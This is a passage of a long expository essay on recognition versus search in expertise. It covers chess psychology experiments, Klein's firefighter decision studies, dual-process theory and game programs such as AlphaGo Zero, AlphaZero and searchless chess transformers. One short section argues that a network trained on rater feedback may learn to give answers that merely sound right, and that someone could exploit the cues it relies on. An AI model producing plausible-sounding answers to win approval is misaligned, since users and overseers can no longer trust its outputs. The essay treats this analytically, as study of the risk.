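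This combined theory is weak because it can accommodate almost any result. It can explain why strong players might search more, since their patterns help them find moves quickly, and why they might search less, since their patterns help them recognize when to stop. Gobet tried to make the theory more definite by proposing that improving players first learn which moves go with which patterns, and only later learn reliable evaluations, which are harder to learn. That order would produce the rise and fall in Saariluoma's results, but it is an assumption, and he chose it to fit results that were already known.

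Campitelli's four players provided a more independent test of the model. His two masters searched at close to the speeds it predicted. But search depth kept increasing with rating up to 2550, without the levelling off that Gobet expected. Four players are too few to show whether the model is right, especially with positions chosen to require deep search, but it makes predictions that a better experiment could refute.

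### Taking away the time

Another approach is to give players less time and see how much worse they play. Recognition takes a second or so, whereas search can take many minutes. If players are nearly as good with a few seconds per move as they are with several minutes, search can't be adding much.

In 1988, Calderwood, Klein and Crandall compared chess games averaging about two and a quarter minutes per move with games at about six seconds per move. Two grandmasters graded the moves, and the grades were only a little lower in the fast games. But the grades in the slow games did not distinguish masters from Class B players, who are at least 400 rating points weaker, so the grading might also have missed a large effect of time.

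In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon instead used the results of matches in which Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played national teams of four to eight players, facing all the players on a team at once. After adding four more matches, Gobet reported Kasparov's median performance rating as 2682. Half of his results fell within a range of about 200 points, a wide spread that is expected when each match has so few games.

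Gobet and Simon considered the loss of strength slight and concluded that recognition contributes much more than looking ahead. In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) doubted that Kasparov would have agreed that the loss was slight. They put it at about 100 rating points, enough to move him from first in the world to about tenth at the time, or to about 60th in 2007. By the Elo formula, a player rated 100 points below an opponent should score about 0.36 per game, so Kasparov at the strength he showed against six opponents at once would lose by a clear margin to Kasparov at his usual strength.

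Both descriptions are right. Recognition, plus whatever calculation he had time for, was enough to make Kasparov one of the best players in the world. Extra thinking time improved his play by enough to separate the best player from the tenth best. These results don't show what percentage of his skill was search, because he could still do some searching when he had less time.

In blitz chess, each player has five minutes for the whole game, so a 40-move game leaves 7.5 seconds per move. The grandmaster in Campitelli's study named about 12 nodes a minute, which is one or two in the time for a blitz move. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, studied three samples of blitz tournaments and found that players' blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in their ordinary ratings, even though blitz gave them less than 5% of the normal time.

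This correlation of about 0.9 is very high. It shows that the best players at slow chess are mostly also the best at fast chess, but not that they play fast chess nearly as well as slow chess. Suppose everyone lost exactly 300 points of strength when playing blitz. The order of the players would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect, yet slow thinking would be worth 300 points to each of them. Tournament results can't reveal such a loss, because both players in a blitz game are short of time.

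The correlation could also come from something other than recognition. Players who calculate well slowly may also calculate well quickly, and players can repeat opening moves from memory. Chassy and Gobet estimated from 76,562 games that masters have memorized about 100,000 opening moves. They call this knowledge "compiled search", since earlier players did the analysis and later players only have to learn the results. A master who plays memorized openings in a blitz game is therefore using the results of a great deal of search without doing any for those moves himself.

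Burns also predicted that if weaker players depend more on search, a shortage of time should reduce the differences between players, but less so at higher skill levels. His data supported both predictions. This suggests that fast processes account for more of the differences among strong players than among weak ones.

Van Harreveld and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that slow processes are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. They looked at games on an internet chess server under different time limits, and at world championship matches. When players had less time, the difference in skill between them predicted the result less well, even in the world championship matches.

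A weak point in their inference is that hurried players also lose games by misjudging the clock or moving a piece to the wrong square. Such accidents make results less predictable, whatever the source of the players' skill. So a weaker link between rating and result shows that time pressure reduces the stronger player's advantage, but not that the lost part of the advantage came from search.

In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst counted mistakes instead of relying on relative results. They compared games that top grandmasters had played against each other at three minutes per move with games between the same players at less than 30 seconds per move. They checked every move with a strong chess program and counted it as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best move. The same players had also played blindfold games, in which they couldn't see the position, at about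 the same speed as the faster games.

They made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in the slow games, 6.85 in the rapid games and 7.63 in the blindfold games. At 40 moves per game, that is about one blunder every five slow games and slightly more than one every four rapid games. The difference between slow and rapid games was statistically reliable, but the difference between rapid and blindfold games was not. Chabris and Hearst concluded that extra time for analysis substantially improves play. They also thought that the controversy over whether recognition or search dominates was perhaps fruitless.

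In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. The players had less than a sixth of the time, yet they made only 36.5% more blunders. He argued that such a large cut in time should have hurt their play much more if their skill depended mainly on search. He also pointed out that a computer check for blunders misses small errors, which may decide more games than blunders do at this level, and that a few careless players could have made most of the blunders.

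Search has steeply diminishing returns, but Gobet's argument relies on its benefit being roughly proportional to the time spent on it. With 35 legal moves in each position, a program that examined all of them would need 35 times as long to search one ply deeper. With a sixth of the time, it would lose about half a ply of depth. Even a program that followed just three moves from each position would lose less than two plies. A player that relies entirely on search can therefore lose most of its time and still search nearly as deep. Recognition theories predict small losses under time pressure, but such losses are also compatible with a large role for search.

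More time may also help recognition, because a player who imagines more positions has more chances to notice a familiar pattern. Chabris and Hearst made this point themselves, and Gobet agreed that his model predicts it. So even a large loss in quality wouldn't show how much of the extra time a player had used for search and how much for recognition.

Campitelli gave his four players a test that comes closer to isolating recognition. He showed them 49 positions in which White had a winning tactical move, each for five seconds, and gave them five more seconds to answer. The grandmaster found 23 of the winning moves, the international master 18, the expert 4 and the Class B player 2. All four had similar reaction times when pressing a button as a coloured circle appeared, so the masters were not simply quicker in general. Strong players can evidently see in seconds what would take others much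 longer to work out. But the grandmaster still missed 26 of the moves, and he would have needed to calculate to find those.

In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making* (2012), Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues examined more directly what calculation adds. They had players think aloud about tactical problems and used a chess program to compare each player's initial preference with his final choice. Both the experts and the less skilled players improved on their first ideas, on easy problems as well as hard ones.

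This design improves on tournament results by comparing the same person with himself on the same position. It shows that deliberation helps even players with very good intuition, which a correlation between blitz and slow chess cannot show. But it used problems with a clear best move, where calculation is especially useful, and a quiet position might give a different result. The first move a player mentions may also be worse than the one he would have played if forced to move at once, since he knows he has time to change his mind.

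## 1985 to 2023: firefighters, two kinds of thinking and when intuition can be trusted

A chess player with a few spare minutes can often improve on the first move that comes to mind. An officer in charge at a burning building may have only seconds to decide, and the psychologist Gary Klein wanted to know how officers make these choices. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) recounts that in Klein's first interview with a fire chief, the chief said "I don't make decisions" and explained that he just followed protocol.

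Klein and his colleagues had guessed that officers short of time would compare only two options instead of many. They thought this was a radical hypothesis, but most of the officers reported considering only one option.

In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a study under contract with the US Army, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire commanders with an average of 23 years' experience. They asked about difficult or unusual incidents and collected 32, mostly fires. For each incident, they drew up a timeline and marked every point where the commander could have acted differently, which gave them 156 decision points. The commanders estimated that they made 132 of these decisions in less than a minute.

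One fire, at an oil pumping station, was so large that the researchers counted it as three incidents. Its figures are separate here:

| How the commander decided | Other incidents | Pumping station | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and knew what to do | 117 | 10 | 127 |
| Compared two or more options | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Invented an option for an unfamiliar problem | 7 | 4 | 11 |

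The commanders compared options at just under 12% of the decision points and relied on recognition at 81%. When they compared options, they usually looked at a single consideration. For example, one commander had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned. He could use what was left of the staircase or bring in a ladder, and he chose the ladder because it was safer.

### Three ways to use recognition

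Klein called his account of this the *recognition-primed decision* model. An expert recognises a situation as typical and so has a sense of what to aim for, what to watch, what should happen next and what people normally do. The expert picks the first workable action and, if in doubt, checks it by imagining carrying it out. Klein later distinguished three variants, and the 1985 interviews contain examples of all three.

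In the simplest variant, the situation is familiar and the action follows immediately. A commander was walking around a burning factory to assess it when he saw flames coming through a wall. He ordered his crew to aim their hoses there and didn't finish the walk.

In the second variant, the expert first has to work out what is going on. One commander knew that a fire was climbing an apartment building's laundry chute and sent a hose to the second floor to stop it. Then he saw smoke coming from under the roof at the front. He worked backwards from the smoke to its cause, picturing how the fire must have gone up the chute to the fourth floor, hit the ceiling and spread along the hall. He then stopped trying to put the fire out, called for more crews and began a search for residents.

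Sometimes the expert notices only that the diagnosis is wrong. Another commander led his men into a house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the room was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues thought he had reacted to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together.

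The third variant adds mental simulation. A driver lay unconscious in a crashed car whose doors wouldn't open, and firefighters were shouting for the hydraulic cutters. The commander noticed the roof supports had snapped. He imagined the crew pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out, including the angle and how they would support his back. He ran through this at least twice and found no problem, so he gave the order, and the rescue worked.

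This kind of simulation is look-ahead with one branch. The commander starts from the present situation, imagines one action, predicts its outcome and judges whether that outcome is acceptable. Klein and colleagues compared it to how de Groot's grandmasters explored a favourite move more and more deeply. It isn't yet search, because the commander isn't choosing between candidates.

Search begins if the first action fails the test. In one rescue, a semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from a sign support on a highway overpass. The commander considered the usual harness, but it fastened from the front, and he realised turning her over would be dangerous. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason, then looked for another way to use it but couldn't find a simple one. Finally he thought of the belts firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. These fasten easily from behind. All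 this took less than a minute.

He considered four candidates without comparing them with each other. He tested each against a standard and stopped at the first that passed, which Herbert Simon called *satisficing*. The amount of search this takes depends on how good the suggestions are. If every suggestion had the same independent chance *p* of being workable, a satisficer would need 1/*p* simulations on average, or 1.25 if 80% of suggestions are workable and ten if only 10% are. Gary Klein accordingly writes in *Recognition-Primed Decision Model* that the model's most critical claim is that experience can make the first option a plausible one.

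The rescue also shows how this method can fail. Ladder belts are made to fit over thick protective coats, and the woman was slender. She slipped through the belt and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander had left the size of the belt out of his simulation. He also could not choose to tie a rope to her wrists, because the idea occurred to him only afterwards, just as the Swiss amateur never considered starting with the winning capture.

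The pumping-station fire tested what experts do when they can't rely much on recognition. An oil tank had ruptured and caught fire in midwinter, and the officers, who came from six small towns, had never seen anything like it. One said "our heads were like stone." They compared or invented options at 12 of their 22 decision points, versus 17 of 134 in the other incidents. They contained the fire after a week, largely because they brought in consultants with experience of such fires. This fits Campitelli and Gobet's view that experts search more when recognition doesn't provide an answer. But these officers also had more time and made most of their decisions in groups, either of which could have led them to discuss options more.

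### What the interviews can't establish

De Groot's players reported their thoughts as they had them, but Klein's commanders were recalling incidents that were often months old. Eleven of the 32 incidents had happened at least three years earlier. A commander who had briefly considered and dismissed an alternative might well have forgotten it.

The 81% also depends on what counts as a decision. The commanders often could not name any alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have tried, or suggested something themselves. A moment counted as a decision point if there was at least one alternative. Counting more of these obvious choices would have raised the share made by recognition. The researchers sorted the decisions partly by inference and did not measure how well independent coders would agree. They also did not study whether the decisions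 were good.

Two features of the study favored finding deliberation. The interviewers first looked for signs that the commanders had weighed options, and turned to other explanations only when they found none. They also picked hard cases, which should have produced more deliberation than routine ones. Still, Klein and colleagues said they were not presenting the data as firm evidence for the model. The interviews make it very plausible that experts often act without comparing options, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

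### Two types of thinking

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein describe Klein's model as a combination of an automatic process that brings a promising action to mind and a deliberate process that simulates it. Their description uses the terms of *dual-process theory*, which Kahneman later made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. His System 1 is automatic and almost effortless, as when a person hears tension in a familiar voice. System 2 is controlled and takes effort, as when a person multiplies 17 by 24 or fills in a tax form.

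Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, avoid the word "system" because it suggests that the brain has exactly two systems. They write instead of Type 1 and Type 2 processes, which they define more narrowly. A Type 1 process is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears and doesn't need working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. A Type 2 process needs working memory and lets a person think about imaginary situations without confusing them with the real one. For example, a chess player who imagines moving a knight has to remember that it hasn't moved.

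Recognition is therefore Type 1, and human search relies on Type 2. But Type 2 includes much more than search. The commander used it to examine a single action when he imagined lifting the roof off the car, and people use it to multiply 17 by 24, which doesn't involve choosing between candidates.

Dual-process theories differ over how the two types of thinking interact. Kahneman, Evans and Stanovich hold a *default-interventionist* view, in which Type 1 quickly supplies an answer and Type 2 may then change it. Steven Sloman proposed a *parallel-competitive* version in 1996, in which both types work on the problem from the start and any conflict is settled afterwards.

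A well-known puzzle shows what the default-interventionist view is meant to explain. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, with the bat priced a dollar higher, and the puzzle asks for the price of the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Checking takes a moment, but according to Kahneman and Klein, about half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard got it wrong, as did up to 90% at less selective ones. On the default-interventionist view, these students accepted the first answer without checking it.

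Evans and Stanovich give two arguments against the parallel version. Type 1 processes are usually much faster, so the fast process would have to wait for the slow one before the person could decide. Working memory is also too limited for people to apply Type 2 thinking to everything they do.

Part of their evidence for two types of thinking comes from experiments on *belief bias*, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. In one set of experiments, 71% of people accepted an invalid argument with the believable conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Only 10% accepted an argument with the same structure but the unbelievable conclusion that some millionaires are not rich people. When people have to hurry or hold something else in memory, they judge validity less accurately and rely more on belief. This increase in belief bias suggests that hurrying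 interferes with one process and leaves another running. If these conditions only made the task harder, people should guess more, which would weaken the influence of both belief and logic.

### Objections to the two types

Critics complain that the features attributed to each type of thinking don't always occur together. One type is usually described as fast, unconscious, automatic and prone to bias, and the other as slow, conscious, controlled and correct. But a process can be fast and conscious, or slow and wrong. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer took six such contrasts, which can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and pointed out that a strict theory of two types would allow only two of the 64 combinations.

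Evans and Stanovich reply that no theorist they know of claims this. They define the two types only by autonomy and the use of working memory, and treat speed, consciousness and accuracy as common correlates. That answers the objection, but the theory then predicts less. If speed is only a correlate, a quick answer doesn't prove that a Type 1 process produced it, so even a five-second chess test can't cleanly isolate recognition. *Only One?*, a 2013 commentary, goes further and argues that the default-interventionist model looks much like the single-process theory that Evans and Stanovich reject.

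De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, makes a different objection, that dual-process theorists wrongly assume intuition can't produce certain answers. For example, a person might win a prize by drawing a red marble from either a small tray with 10 marbles, one of them red, or a large tray with 100 marbles, nine of them red. The small tray gives a better chance, 10% against 9%, but people often choose the large one because it has more red marbles. The usual explanation is that intuition counts the red marbles and only deliberation can take the proportions into account.

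If so, people should need time and mental effort to answer correctly. Early studies found this, but De Neys reports that later ones often found little or no effect. In research on cooperation, for example, a meta-analysis found that limiting deliberation raised the share of generous choices by only about 3 percentage points. Bago and De Neys had people answer reasoning problems twice, first under a deadline while remembering something else, and then with time to think. Many of those who ended up with the right answer had already given it the first time.

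De Neys adds that the assumption makes it hard to explain why anyone starts to deliberate. If intuition produces only the wrong answer, it gives no sign that more thought is needed, so a person would have to deliberate to discover that deliberation was worthwhile. He suggests that people have several intuitions of different strengths, and deliberate when these are too close in strength.

This leaves room for the weaker claim that some answers come more often from deliberation than from intuition. Evans and Stanovich already accepted that Type 1 processes can be right and Type 2 processes biased. De Neys acknowledges this and criticizes the assumption about problems where the two are supposed to conflict. Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, agrees with his criticism but objects that De Neys also relies on such problems, which set the two processes against each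 other and so reveal little about what either can do alone. Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023), in *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, see little justification for keeping the distinction.

Frankish (2023), in *Toward dual-process theory 3.0*, proposes that System 1 starts, generates and sustains System 2 thinking. Similarly, in Gobet's chess model, most of the moves in a long calculation come from recognised patterns. If this is right, deliberation largely consists of using intuition repeatedly, and evidence that someone is deliberating doesn't show that they have stopped using intuition.

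### When an expert's intuition is reliable

Kahneman and Klein started with opposite attitudes to expert intuition. Klein had spent years admiring fire commanders. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost useless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. They spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed, and found that they agreed on most things.

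They adopted Simon's view that skilled intuition is simply recognition, and drew from it two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, which are things a person can observe that have a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have enough opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers went through specific cases with them and identified the signs they were using, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults.

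Stock picking doesn't meet the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's future value, the price would already reflect it. Long-term political forecasting seems just as hopeless. Philip Tetlock studied it for many years and found that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. His predictions kept coming true because he was infecting the people he examined.

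In an unpredictable environment, simple statistical formulas tend to do better than people. A review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, found that formulas were more accurate in 63, about equal in 65 and less accurate in only 8. Formulas can use weak cues that people miss, and they apply them the same way every time. In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians judged from test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, and on new cases the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician because it applied the clinician's rule consistently.

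One difficulty with the two conditions is knowing in advance whether an environment is regular enough. If the only evidence that it contains valid cues is that experts do well in it, then explaining their success by those cues is circular. The argument about stock prices avoids this, since it doesn't depend on how well traders perform. The verdict on political forecasting depends much more on the experts' failure, and Kahneman and Klein admit that Tetlock's result wasn't obvious beforehand.

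The conditions also apply to particular tasks rather than whole professions. An auditor may be very good at judging unpaid accounts and poor at detecting fraud. Kahneman thinks this helps explain overconfidence, because success at one task makes people trust their judgment on similar-seeming tasks.

Confidence is generally a poor guide to accuracy. Kahneman and Klein say it often depends on how well the available information fits together, whatever its quality, so a few weak and repetitive facts can feel convincing. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. People who feel sure of their first answer also spend less time rethinking it, and Evans and Stanovich cite experiments in which this happened even on tasks where confidence had no relation to accuracy.

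Experts are better at noticing that a situation is odd than at noticing that their own judgement is unreliable. The commander in the house with the basement fire could tell that something was wrong, but he did not know where the feeling came from.

Larrick and Feiler also argue that practice turns Type 2 steps into Type 1 steps. Learner drivers have to remember to check the blind spot, but with experience they do it without thinking. This only weakly supports the idea that practice turns search into recognition, because the learners were following instructions rather than comparing possible actions.

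### A good move that hides a better one

Chess meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions unusually well. Its rules never change, and players get clear results from thousands of games. Yet strong players' intuition can still fail systematically. In the *Einstellung effect*, named after the German word for a mental set, a familiar solution comes to mind and keeps people from finding a better one.

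Saariluoma had found that masters tend to choose a familiar checkmate over a shorter one. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet investigated why by showing expert players a position and asking for the shortest win. The position contained a five-move "smothered mate", in which a knight checkmates a king boxed in by its own pieces. Every good player knows this sequence. The position also contained a less familiar win in three moves. The players quickly saw the smothered mate, and many never found the shorter win.

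To test whether the shorter win was just too hard for them, the researchers changed the position slightly so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Players of similar strength then usually found the three-move win. In experiments published in 2008, the familiar solution reduced experts' performance to roughly that of players three standard deviations (about 600 rating points) weaker. The strongest players were the least affected.

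The players who missed the shorter win said they were looking for something better. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, tracked their eye movements and found that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate and neglected those that mattered for the shorter win. Their first idea was still directing their attention while they believed they had put it aside.

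This is a problem for any account in which deliberation independently checks intuition. These players were deliberating, and they had time and a reason to continue. But the pattern they had recognised kept drawing their attention back to the same parts of the board, which limited the alternatives they could think of and how much a longer search could help.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that when the familiar move was a blunder, all of the experts avoided it and gradually shifted their attention elsewhere. So experts can reject a familiar idea that fails, but they have trouble looking past one that works, because it gives them no reason to look at a different part of the board. Klein's model suggests the same weakness, since imagining carrying out an action can reveal that it won't work but not that there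 is a better one.

Experts' patterns remain useful despite this effect. A five-move checkmate still wins the game, and in most positions the familiar idea is a good one. Intuition that meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions is reliable on average, but it can still lead to predictable mistakes in unusual cases.

### Applying the two conditions to training data

Kahneman and Klein were writing about people, so applying their conditions to a neural network is an inference. A regular environment would correspond to training data in which the inputs predict the right outputs, and an opportunity to learn would correspond to having enough examples of each kind of situation, with accurate feedback on each example.

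A network should then develop good heuristics for situations that are common in its training data and have consistent outcomes. Chess should be close to the best case, so a chess network that plays well without search doesn't show that heuristics would be as good at, for example, predicting the effects of a new law. Like auditors, a network should also do well on some tasks and poorly on others that a human observer would consider similar.

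Misleading feedback should be more dangerous than missing feedback. If human raters reward answers that merely sound right, a network would learn to give such answers, and its training score would keep improving, much as the physician's predictions kept coming true. Evans and Stanovich describe a related danger for people. Advertisers and others can learn which cues trigger a heuristic and arrange them for their own benefit. Someone who knew which cues a network relied on could exploit it the same way.

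The Einstellung experiments suggest that a network might miss a better but rarer answer when a common pattern in its training data leads to an acceptable one. Tests that only check whether answers are acceptable would not reveal this. Researchers could look for it by copying Bilalić's control, which means removing the familiar solution and seeing whether the network then finds the better one.

The comparison is weakest for data with only faint regularities. People do badly with such data partly because they are inconsistent and overlook weak cues. A trained network is a statistical method and may have neither problem, so it could develop useful heuristics where human experts can't, as Goldberg's formulas did.

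We also can't tell from the conditions whether a network will search. Search may not make up for unreliable heuristics. The pumping-station officers deliberated more when they had no experience to rely on, but they made little progress until people with experience arrived. As Rohin Shah pointed out, search generalizes well only if the system judges the consequences of its options correctly. If it has to learn to do so from the same poor data as its heuristics, its search will be unreliable too.

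## 2016 to 2024: game programs that turn search into intuition

A program given the rules of a board game can work out exactly where each move leads, but there can be too many moves to search them all. A game of Go starts with 361 places to put a stone, so a program needs some way to pick out the few moves worth examining, which human players do by recognition.

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, by four games to one. It used neural networks to guide its search. Its *policy network* gave each move a probability, so the search could concentrate on likely moves. Its *value network* estimated who would win from a position, so the program could evaluate a line without following it to the end of the game. In Gobet's model of chess players, familiar patterns serve the same two purposes.

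AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts. In 2017 two groups independently published a way to train such networks without human games.

### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, took the idea of turning search into intuition from dual-process theory. They argued that people learning a board game use intuition to choose which lines to analyse, that repeated analysis improves their intuition, and that better intuition improves their analysis. They gave no evidence that people learn this way, but they built a training method that follows the same cycle and called it *expert iteration*.

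The method needs a slow player, called the expert, which is a search procedure, and a fast player, called the apprentice, which is a network. Each round has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a varied set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records which moves it prefers.
3. The apprentice trains to imitate those preferences.
4. The expert starts using the improved apprentice to guide its search, which makes it stronger.

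Anthony and colleagues tested this on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with stones. Their first expert was a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many games from the current position, favoring moves that have done well so far, and then plays the move it simulated most often. Their version ran 10,000 simulations per move and finished each one with random moves, so it used no knowledge of Hex beyond the rules.

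The first test measured how much of this search a network could learn. The network trained on 100,000 of the search's decisions and then on three more batches of the same size. It then played 162 games against that search, choosing its own moves without any simulations, and won 87.

The network's playing strength depended on which output of the search it was trained to predict. One version learned only which move the search had chosen, while another learned what share of the simulations each move had received. Both failed to predict the search's choice about 47% of the time, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are nearly equal, the search divides its simulations between them, so the second network was penalized little for preferring either one, and its training could focus on positions where the choice mattered.

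Next, they used the network to guide the search. This halved the search's speed, but the combined program won 97% of its games against the original search. Doubling the number of simulations without the network won only 56%. Good suggestions therefore improved play much more than extra search did, as Gobet and Simon had argued about chess players.

Later apprentices comfortably beat experts from earlier rounds of training. The final program, using its search, won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program with hand-written rules for discarding bad moves. Both ran 10,000 simulations per move. The program also learned stronger play faster than a network that trained only on the results of its own games, without a search to imitate.

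### AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described the other version of this loop, in a program called AlphaGo Zero. Its single network had two outputs, one for the policy and one for the value. The network started with random parameters, and the program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, with 1,600 simulations for each move. Anthony and colleagues estimated that AlphaGo Zero used roughly 100,000 times as much computation in training as the Hex program did.

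Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the result counts towards every move on the way there. At each step of a simulation, the program takes the move with the highest score on this formula:

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*T* / (1 + *N*)

*Q* is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. *P* is the probability the policy output gives the move. *N* is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and *T* is the number that have tried any move from this position. The constant *c* sets how much weight the program gives to exploring.

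For example, suppose that *c* is 1 and that 16 simulations have tried one of two moves:

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| *P*, the network's probability | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| *N*, simulations so far | 15 | 1 |
| *Q*, average value so far | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Exploration term | 0.8 × 4 / 16 = 0.20 | 0.2 × 4 / 2 = 0.40 |
| Score | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The next simulation tries B, although the network rates A higher and the only earlier simulation of B gave a slightly poor result. Suppose this simulation finds a strong follow-up worth 0.65. B's average rises to 0.30 and its score to about 0.57, against 0.31 for A, so the program continues with B. If the follow-up had been bad, the search would have gone back to A. The network's initial rating determines where the search starts, but the simulation results gradually outweigh it.

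Suppose that after 1,600 simulations A has received 400 and B 1,200. The network had given these moves probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, and training now pushes them towards 0.25 and 0.75. To do this, the learning algorithm changes the parameters to reduce the quantity

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

plus a small penalty for large parameters. Here *z* is the result of the game (1 or −1) and *v* is the result the network predicted. For each move, *π* is its share of the simulations and *p* is the network's probability. In the example, the second part is 1.26 with the old probabilities and falls to its minimum of 0.56 when they match the search. When a similar position comes up again, B will be the move the network prefers at once, and the search can spend its simulations on what happens afterwards.

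Silver and colleagues trained a larger network for 40 days and rated it with and without search:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network only | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search, 5 seconds per move | 5,185 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was nearly as strong as a program that had beaten a professional player by searching. Search added 2,130 rating points, so AlphaGo Zero with search should almost never lose to the network alone. The exact gap is uncertain because the top ratings, which are far above any human player's, come from games between programs.

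Silver and colleagues also trained a network to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to copy moves found by a search that used the network itself, so those moves got better as the network improved, while the human moves stayed the same.

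One of the first things human beginners learn in Go is the *ladder*, a capturing sequence that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only much later in its training, probably because a beginner can follow one mentally by repeating a simple step, while a network has to recognise from the current position how a long chase will end.

### Positions per move

DeepMind then built AlphaZero, which applied the method to chess and shogi as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, estimated that for each decision a human grandmaster searches hundreds of moves, AlphaZero tens of thousands, and the best conventional chess engines tens of millions. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told reporters that a grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 positions, according to VentureBeat. Both figures are reasonable, since Campitelli's grandmaster named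 several hundred on hard problems.

AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, while the conventional engine Stockfish examined about 60 million. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that it also beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, examining about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. They suggest that its network lets it concentrate on promising lines, which is "arguably a more humanlike approach to searching".

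A grandmaster still searches far less than AlphaZero, but AlphaZero is also much stronger than any grandmaster, so the difference in search doesn't show that human recognition is better. A fair comparison would reduce AlphaZero's search until it played at a grandmaster's level.

Selective search hasn't replaced broad search in chess either. Stockfish now uses a small, fast neural network to evaluate positions, and it can search more than 500 million positions per second on the best hardware, according to the release notes for Stockfish 18. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish's rating on one list of computer players in April 2026 as 3652, against 3444 for Leela, the open-source program based on AlphaZero's method.

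The benefit of extra search also shrinks quickly. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a chess network that rated 1,658 on its own and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points.

### Playing chess without search

Programmers can also leave the search out of the finished program. *Amortization* means training a system to directly give the answers that an extensive search would have found. The search takes place during training, and each later answer takes little computation.

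In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how far this could go. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second on every legal move in every position to estimate the moving player's chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one computer 8,864 days. They trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict these estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters and 16 layers.

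To choose a move, the program runs this network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. This is technically a one-ply search, but the program never examines the opponent's replies, so the network has to predict from the board alone whether a sacrifice works.

The program reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have memorized most of the answers. The network learned judgements that carry over to new positions. Chassy and Gobet's masters also use the results of earlier search when they play memorized openings, but each memorized move is only useful in the position it belongs to.

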